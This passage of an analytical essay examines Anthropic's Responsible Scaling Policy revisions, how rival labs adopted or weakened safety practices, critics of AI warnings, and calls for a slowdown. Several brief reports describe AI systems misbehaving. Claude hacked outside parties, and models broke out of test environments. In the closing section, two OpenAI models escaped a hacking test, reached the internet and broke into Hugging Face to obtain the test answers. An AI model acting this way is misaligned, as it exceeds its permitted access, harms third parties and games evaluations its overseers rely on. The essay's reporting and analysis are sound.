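Anthropic also responded to SB 53 with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than the RSP. It kept the two apart because it wanted the RSP to cover only its most important measures against catastrophe. But this means the legal penalties apply mainly to the compliance framework, while Anthropic can keep revising its voluntary promises.

### The RSP's first eight revisions

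Anthropic revised the RSP eight times in less than three years. The first revision, in October 2024, came with an admission. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy during the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of how well models act on their own without updating the policy to match.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step, so those tests may have understated what the models could do.
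- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the promised safety margin, a sixfold gap in effective computing power between the tested model and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then changed the rules so that two of them would no longer have broken the policy. It allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. It also dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not yet support such precise predictions.

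Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The revision added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. It also changed the response to a model that can copy itself and survive without human help, which would now lead to more tests, whereas the earlier policy had required stronger safeguards.

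In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, followed on 14 May and no longer required the company's next level of security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that weapons-makers were more likely to get past a model's filters than to obtain a stolen copy. That may well be right, but the company loosened the standard about a week before it first switched on that level of security and had to meet it.

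### Version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0) because it feared having to pause alone while careless rivals carried on. The company wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

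Anthropic's plans for itself differ most from its recommendations for the whole industry when it comes to AI that greatly speeds up research. At that stage, it thinks every frontier developer should be able to make a strong case that its models are secure, even against thieves backed by a major state and against its own most privileged employees, including the chief executive. It also thinks developers should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and public reports. It says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

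Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, they apply to models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes its lead is no longer significant.
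- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall standard and delay until it can.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety arguments. Anthropic's leaders already describe the industry in roughly this way. Amodei hopes that the most careful company will lead the others to improve, but under these terms a single careless competitor can release Anthropic from its duty to wait.

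Anthropic can still choose to wait, as version 3.1 states explicitly. In November 2026 it delayed a large training run by at least six weeks, though no rule required it to.

Mowshowitz, a critic of the rewrite, accepts that it was better for Anthropic to announce the change than to break its promise later without warning. But he thinks people had relied on the promise when they made important decisions, so breaking it will make agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. In a second essay, he calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations for the whole industry while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

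Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is harsher. She thinks the RSP always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as fraud and ordinary errors. She sees the rewrite as a signal that Anthropic is "open for business". The timing made her reading somewhat plausible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day Anthropic published version 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But Anthropic refused, which a company that put customers first in everything would not have done.

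The promise to pause spread through the industry, along with the exception for careless rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By July 2026, outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

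Some later revisions made Anthropic easier to check, and others made it harder. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that elects some of the company's directors, the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Since July, however, it has had to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it used to show them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, but employees are among the people best placed to object if the public version leaves out something important.

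Version 3 also introduced public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build a system that finds ways past the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

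### Crossing the research threshold

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met when AI's contributions help to double the pace of progress. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers would also meet it, but the company doesn't think it is close to having one.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. He also compared the filing with earlier versions. In October Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a big acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before.

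Anthropic had found the threshold hard to define. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. A narrower definition, which took effect on 8 July, excluded cases in which AI's help only made up for a slowdown from other causes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold.

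Anthropic based its November decision on its expectations of future models, not on measurements of current ones. This is the more cautious way to apply such a rule, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of METR's findings. He said revealing what was driving the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

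Under earlier versions of the RSP, crossing the threshold could have forced a pause. Under version 3, crossing it brings real obligations that are far easier to keep than a pause. Anthropic must do the logging, research and alignment tests it had planned, and it must get outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and leaves out important information.

### Calvin's nine items

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had campaigned for SB 53 at the nonprofit Encode, asked in public what kind of company Anthropic had become. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's evidence, nine items from the previous year:

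1. Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
3. Claude came to "lead" 26% of AI development tasks.
4. The company spent enormous amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research.
5. It abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in version 3 of the RSP.
6. It was the first company to add a weaker compliance framework to its main policy, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.
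7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back.
8. After the White House reached an accord with AI companies on superintelligence, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

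In a long reply, Amodei treated the first four items as ordinary business that predated his September call for a slower pace, and defended the fifth and sixth as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them.

Calling the first four items ordinary business doesn't really answer Calvin. Chips, computing power and automated research speed up progress, and critics object that a company which fears the pace treats adding to it as normal. The ninth item bears most directly on whether safety practices spread. Anthropic had its best success in state law, but its draft bill would have replaced part of that law with federal rules. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

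Amodei argued that the steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost outweighed Calvin's list. Besides its work on SB 53, he mentioned its support for chip export restrictions, which had caused trouble with partners it depends on, and his call in June for the government to have the power to block model releases. He also said that Anthropic was the first frontier company to refuse to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, even those operating from other countries, and that as far as he knew it was still the only one.

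Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He suspects that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice. But even a sacrifice made purely for safety shows only that Anthropic is willing to make one, and the race to the top requires its rivals to make sacrifices too.

### What rivals did about the expensive choices

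Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. It offered them only to selected partners until June, so that companies could repair their systems before such abilities became widely available. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing this.

Holding back a release is an older idea. In 2019, OpenAI kept the full version of GPT-2 from the public for nine months because it feared misuse. Delaying a release also sets a company back less than pausing development, because the company can keep using the model for its own research.

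Biological safeguards are the best example of an expensive safety practice that spread, though Anthropic and OpenAI were probably both responding to the same danger at about the same time. Anthropic turned on its strong filters in May 2025, and OpenAI applied comparable protections to its ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI had warned in February that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, and its own framework already required safeguards for models that could.

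Anthropic has since tightened its filters. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company could confidently say that its 2025 models were too weak to help a skilled user much with dangerous biology, but it can't say the same of its current models. The filters therefore also block a good deal of harmless research. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, writes that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors sometimes advertise more permissive models. If he is right, the market is rewarding less careful companies, the opposite of what the race to the top predicts.

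Even Anthropic, which introduced the filters, found them hard to maintain. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* describes a lapse that the company disclosed in its August Risk Report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, some traffic from contractors who rated its models' answers did not pass through the biological filters. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic rechecked them, it flagged 1,197 conversations as possibly worrying, about nine per million exchanges. It found no clear case of meaningful help towards a weapon, but it raised its estimate of the risk because a safeguard it had believed was working had been off for months.

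Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense gave a rival the chance to support the company at some sacrifice. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

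Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. This public support is the kind of reward Amodei has in mind, but it came too late or was too small to stop a competitor from taking the contract.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, has published an AI Safety Index since 2024. An independent panel of experts grades each company from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists the six areas they cover: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

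| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

Anthropic ranked highest and Meta failed in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, according to an IEEE Spectrum account relayed in a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved closer to Anthropic during 2025, as expected in a race to the top, but this stopped in the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of the eight companies graded in both December and July, only Meta improved, while four got worse. Mistral promised a safety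 framework at Seoul and received an F for it two years later.

The institute changed some of its indicators between editions, so small differences in scores mean little. It also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its index rewards companies for disclosing what they do. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify that any particular model is safe.

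The grades by area are more useful than the totals. The three best companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all did best on information sharing, which concerns how openly they describe their work, with a B+ and two B−s. All three got their worst grades, two D+s and a D, on existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

### Do only the cheap practices spread?

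Other companies have mostly copied the safety practices. They copied frameworks and model reports, which took staff time and perhaps a few weeks. They also copied the promise to stop when stopping was a distant possibility, then weakened it as their models became more capable. As far as Amodei knows, no other company has followed Anthropic in refusing Chinese-controlled customers. OpenAI accepted, on its own terms, the military work that Anthropic had turned down.

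Biological filters are the exception, and they suggest that price alone doesn't determine whether companies copy a safety practice. A company whose model helps a terrorist faces lawsuits and disgrace whatever its rivals do, so each company has its own reason to pay for filters. The filters also annoy fairly few customers. A company that pauses alone, by contrast, takes the whole loss while its rivals gain customers.

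A law that applies to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Tegmark told Axios that the companies have themselves to blame for the race, because they could have pushed years ago to make their voluntary commitments binding. Anthropic can answer that it supported SB 53. But that law made only the less burdensome practices compulsory and left the rest to each company's judgement.

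## Does warning about AI danger itself feed the race?

Critics argue that warning the public about AI can speed up its development, even though giving a warning doesn't require a frontier model. They have different reasons, which people often conflate. Some say that talk of all-powerful AI makes founders, investors and governments want it. Others say that talk of a race makes people behave as if they were in one. A third group thinks the warnings are marketing or a bid for favourable laws, and a fourth thinks they draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

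### Making AI attractive

To convince people that AI could destroy humanity, a campaigner first has to convince them that it could be enormously powerful. Some listeners will remember the power and forget the danger, and others will decide that they had better build it themselves. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that this is how the leading AI companies began. Much of his history concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on superintelligence did more than anyone's to start the movement against it:

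- Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's research institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events.
- Tallinn, another important early investor in DeepMind, was also the most important donor to Yudkowsky's wider circle.
- Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on AI's dangers. Months later they helped to found OpenAI.
- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
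- From 2015 to 2022, leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, helped AI companies to recruit at its conferences.

Altman supported part of this account in 2023, when he said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI and had played an important role in the decision to start OpenAI.

Landau-Taylor says that people foresaw the problem. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether their campaign might inspire the research they feared. He recalls that both thought this entirely plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

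His history shows that the people who warned about AI and the people who built it knew each other well, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted the builders. Thiel feared that the Singularity would come too late, and Legg came to the field through Kurzweil, an optimist. The danger mattered more to OpenAI's founders, but the very large sums came only after ChatGPT's success. Warnings probably helped start two companies, but they explain much less of the spending since 2022.

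Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments. If campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, he writes, it will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology for a century.

Governments have so far responded in both ways. After two prominent open letters in the spring of 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes by May 2024. But that year a commission advising Congress also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive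 soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from acquiring it first.

The Trump administration's AI policy is a problem for Landau-Taylor's theory because it suggests that a government can race without believing the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, one of the administration's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet the administration made global dominance in AI its goal.

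Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticizing AI hype, suspects that the warnings also made the Pentagon more eager for AI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he suggests that this may partly explain why Hegseth was so aggressive when Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude. But the Pentagon was already using Claude, which is reason enough for it to want fewer restrictions.

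Landau-Taylor also denies that delaying AI, as campaigners want, would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling complex problems. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, a reader replied that most people who want more time want it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates whatever happens to institutions. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread with the same title, another reader added that dangerous AI would probably do limited damage first, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from it.

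A warning can attract a listener to the race or deter them, depending on which belief it changes more. In the earlier calculation about the United States and China, the advantage of winning was *q*(*W* − *L*), where *q* is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI and *W* − *L* is how much it then matters who won. Suppose a warning triples an official's estimate of *W* − *L*. If it also lowers their estimate of *q* from 90% to 60%, the advantage they see in winning doubles, but if it lowers *q* to 15%, that advantage halves.

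Describing AI as immensely powerful but controllable gives a government more reason to race than saying that nobody could control it. This is awkward for Amodei, who argues that the danger is serious and that good choices can make it very small. He may be right on both points, but an ambitious government could take them as encouragement to race.

### Talking about a race

A person can warn that AI is dangerous without saying that anyone is racing to build it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. Drawing on their work, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes one way this could happen, in which people who think of research as a fierce competition instead of a shared project start to treat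 ethical considerations as obstacles.

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and wrote that the story of an American race with China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He and three co-authors then studied who promotes the story and what they gain from it, and Transformer's article is based on that study.

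Companies have found the argument about competition with China useful. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's 2025 suggestions to the White House for national AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and at least once in every proposal. Lawfare describes advertisements that used the same argument to support a moratorium on state AI laws.

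Politicians in both parties have adopted this language. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

All this shows that lobbyists expect race talk to work. It is weaker evidence that such talk does work, because a politician who dislikes regulation may find China a convenient reason to oppose it. California passed SB 53 despite years of race talk. The federal government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if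 it were racing.

The more serious worry is that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't obviously racing towards superintelligence now but may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it shows the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

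Fear of a rival has driven AI spending before. In the 1980s, partly out of anxiety about Japan, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects and the power of AI companies, calls the programme a universally acknowledged failure.

Some of the people who warn about AI have promoted the race story themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that Amodei and Altman both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei can answer that the rivalry is real and that keeping quiet about it wouldn't end it. Chinese companies' models are indeed less than a year behind, but the race story also depends on what the Chinese government wants, which the gap between models doesn't show.

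### Marketing and regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. On this theory, Anthropic frightens politicians into passing complicated rules that a rich company can afford to follow but a start-up can't. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

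Marcus's version concerns investors and the public. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they had taken the first formal step towards an initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public. They were also floating ideas for slowing the whole industry down. Marcus told the news agency behind Daily Sabah's report that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", an attempt to deal with a public backlash before the offering.

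Anthropic does profit from its reputation for caution. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) noticed how often Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, presented Claude's "constitution", the written principles that set it apart from rival models, as a protection against various dangers. But Kahn didn't think Amodei was insincere. Amodei's essay also recommends higher taxes, perhaps specifically on AI companies' profits, which would be an unlikely proposal if he were writing to attract investors.

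The capture theory is easier to test, because a company trying to shut out newcomers should favour rules that fall hardest on them. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its main duties on large frontier developers and so mostly spares start-ups. Anthropic's support for export controls, which hurt Chinese competitors, fits the theory better, as does its draft federal bill, which would replace parts of state law. But a company that sincerely feared AI might support all of these measures too, so the theory explains some of Anthropic's lobbying without showing that the fear behind it is false.

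Sacks has interests of his own. Transformer describes him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which would benefit from light AI regulation.

### Do the people who warn believe it?

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, his colleagues Hubinger and Marks voiced concern about AI rather than distancing themselves from him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Coxon said that executives expressed fear in private and toned it down for the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three. Axios journalists had been talking to dozens of people inside the AI companies for months and found them increasingly "spooked".

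Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and that Sacks's accusation was convenient for accelerationists in the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors. He based this on long experience of judging what companies tell him, so it is more an informed opinion than a finding.

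There is better evidence from before the money arrived, from people who were not helping to sell stock at the time. Legg was asking job applicants about AGI's dangers when many of them thought the subject was crazy. Altman and Musk discussed safety in 2015 in private emails that became public only because of their later court case. Coxon gave up his unvested shares.

The claim that a product might kill everyone also has drawbacks as advertising. It may persuade investors that the technology is powerful, but it also gives politicians a reason to ban it, as Sanders proposed after Coxon's posts. Hubinger and Marks made their statements while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, when a company concerned about publicity would probably have preferred them to say less.

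The people giving these warnings may be wrong even though they are sincere. People who fear AI founded Anthropic and hired others who shared the fear, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. Axios also conceded that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings.

Someone can also believe in the danger and still exaggerate their willingness to do something about it. Marcus's remark about marketing was aimed at the companies' talk of slowing down, so showing that their leaders sincerely fear extinction doesn't rebut it. Olson wrote in her September column, carried by Mint, that Anthropic didn't seem to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it had recently refused to let a British government agency test its latest model. But Anthropic's decision in November to delay a large training run is evidence that it is willing to act.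 The evidence that its leaders believe what they say about the danger is strong, but it is still mixed on whether they will make large sacrifices to address it.

### Drawing attention from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah's news agency that "the real danger is not in the future". She thinks it is already here, in lost jobs, expanded surveillance and the growing concentration of power.

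The AI Now Institute has developed this criticism most fully. It argues that warnings of extinction portray flawed systems as all-powerful, which helps to sell them, and feed the idea of an arms race with China. It calls this a "Streisand effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. It also thinks the warnings reduce a broad debate about AI to a choice between going faster and going slower. In its view, this treats the people who build AI as the experts and gives less say to nurses or parents who know first-hand what it does in hospitals and schools.

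Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* applies the argument to government. It argues that workers and people under algorithmic surveillance have to rely on outdated laws while officials set up task forces on frontier AI and draft risk templates for systems that don't yet exist.

This criticism is partly about fairness and doesn't depend on extinction being impossible. It also assumes that attention is limited, so concern about one danger comes at the expense of another. That is plausible for a legislature with a crowded calendar, but the public's worries seem to have grown together. The biggest public reaction yet to a warning about extinction came when people were already angry about the more immediate problem of electricity prices. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports a survey from around the time of Coxon's resignation in which 77% of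 respondents worried that data centres would raise those prices.

The institute's premise that AI's powers are mostly mythology has also become harder to defend. It relied on a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, models have broken out of test environments and hacked real companies, and AI has helped speed up AI research. People worried about future dangers had predicted this kind of hacking, which is now a present harm. Measures such as outside audits and whistleblower protection can help with both present and future dangers, but they do little for someone whom an algorithm has unfairly refused a job, so the complaint about neglected victims is still valid.

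### Where the criticisms conflict

Sacks thinks the warnings are a pretence and fears they will slow AI down. Landau-Taylor describes sincere people whose campaign backfired, and fears the warnings will speed AI up. A single warning might do both, for instance by helping to pass a state law and inspiring a military programme. But a critic who uses both arguments should say which effect is larger.

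Marcus can make two of these charges without contradicting himself because he directs them at different groups. He accuses the companies of marketing, and he says independent campaigners mean well but exaggerate.

Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company does harm anyway. Albergotti quotes him accusing it of "tractability washing", or making an unsolved problem look solvable. "If they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI," Shapira said. His complaint is about building AI, so if he is right, Anthropic's staff should stop training frontier models and keep warning people. Landau-Taylor would have them reconsider the warnings as well.

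### How the public has responded

Warnings can also build support for restraint. In 2023 polls taken after the first open letters, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause in development. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, commissioned in July of that year by Colson's AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% agreed with the same statement.

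These figures don't show how many people the warnings had persuaded, because they include no earlier measurement for comparison. It is also easy to agree that something should be a priority when the question doesn't mention the trade-offs.

The reaction to Coxon in September 2026 was much larger than the reaction to Jan Leike or Sharma. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, and about one million for Sharma's farewell to Anthropic. Within roughly 48 hours, Cruz, who had talked of beating China the year before, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

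Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the difference, since more senior people had said much the same before. He thinks the timing was better. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them. He also suggests there may have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. They also don't show lasting support for any particular law.

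Still, the audience for these warnings has changed, which weakens Landau-Taylor's argument. In 2010 the few people who took superintelligence seriously included some who could start or fund a company to build it. By 2026 anyone with the money to build frontier AI had already heard that it might be immensely powerful, so another warning was unlikely to attract many more builders. The main exception is governments, which could still start large programmes of their own. The people hearing the warning for the first time were mostly voters, who can't build frontier AI but can elect politicians who would restrict it.

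An American survey gives some evidence that frightened voters would favour restraint. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who saw AI as riskier were considerably more likely to support slowing it down and banning some kinds of it. This is a correlation, and people who already dislike AI may both exaggerate its risks and want to ban it. The survey also found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support such measures. If both links are causal, Anthropic's warnings make people more willing to restrict AI, while its reputation for care makes them less willing.

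## What happened when the companies called for a slowdown?

In January 2026 Amodei called it untenable to slow AI substantially, but by September he was asking the whole industry to do so. If the race to the top works, such a call from a leading company should move rivals and governments towards restraint, and the company should make some sacrifices before they do. If the critics are right, the companies should keep training, selling and raising money while calling for a slowdown. Events from June to early December provide evidence for both views.

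### A pause with conditions attached

In June, Anthropic set out its terms for a slowdown in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark thought the eightfold figure overstated the real gain.

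Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. If a pause could be reliably verified, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They explained that verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses equipment with many other purposes, and a company that secretly carried on while others stopped could take the lead.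 An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

They didn't specify those terms, and "expect" is a weak word for a commitment. Anthropic did promise, without waiting for anyone else, to research how to verify a pause. They argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it changes who is in front without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing.

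### The employees' letter

At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

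The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so the number of signatures may overstate support for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised this wording because people could sign without agreeing on whether the time had come. Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is strong evidence that people inside the companies feared what was coming, but weaker evidence that they wanted to stop.

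*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by publication. Hassabis had recently proposed an international standards body for new AI models, with support from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented under the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Three weeks later, OpenAI partly stopped unilaterally.

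### OpenAI stops, twice

In July, two OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment. According to The Decoder, they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, worked out that the AI company Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke into its systems.

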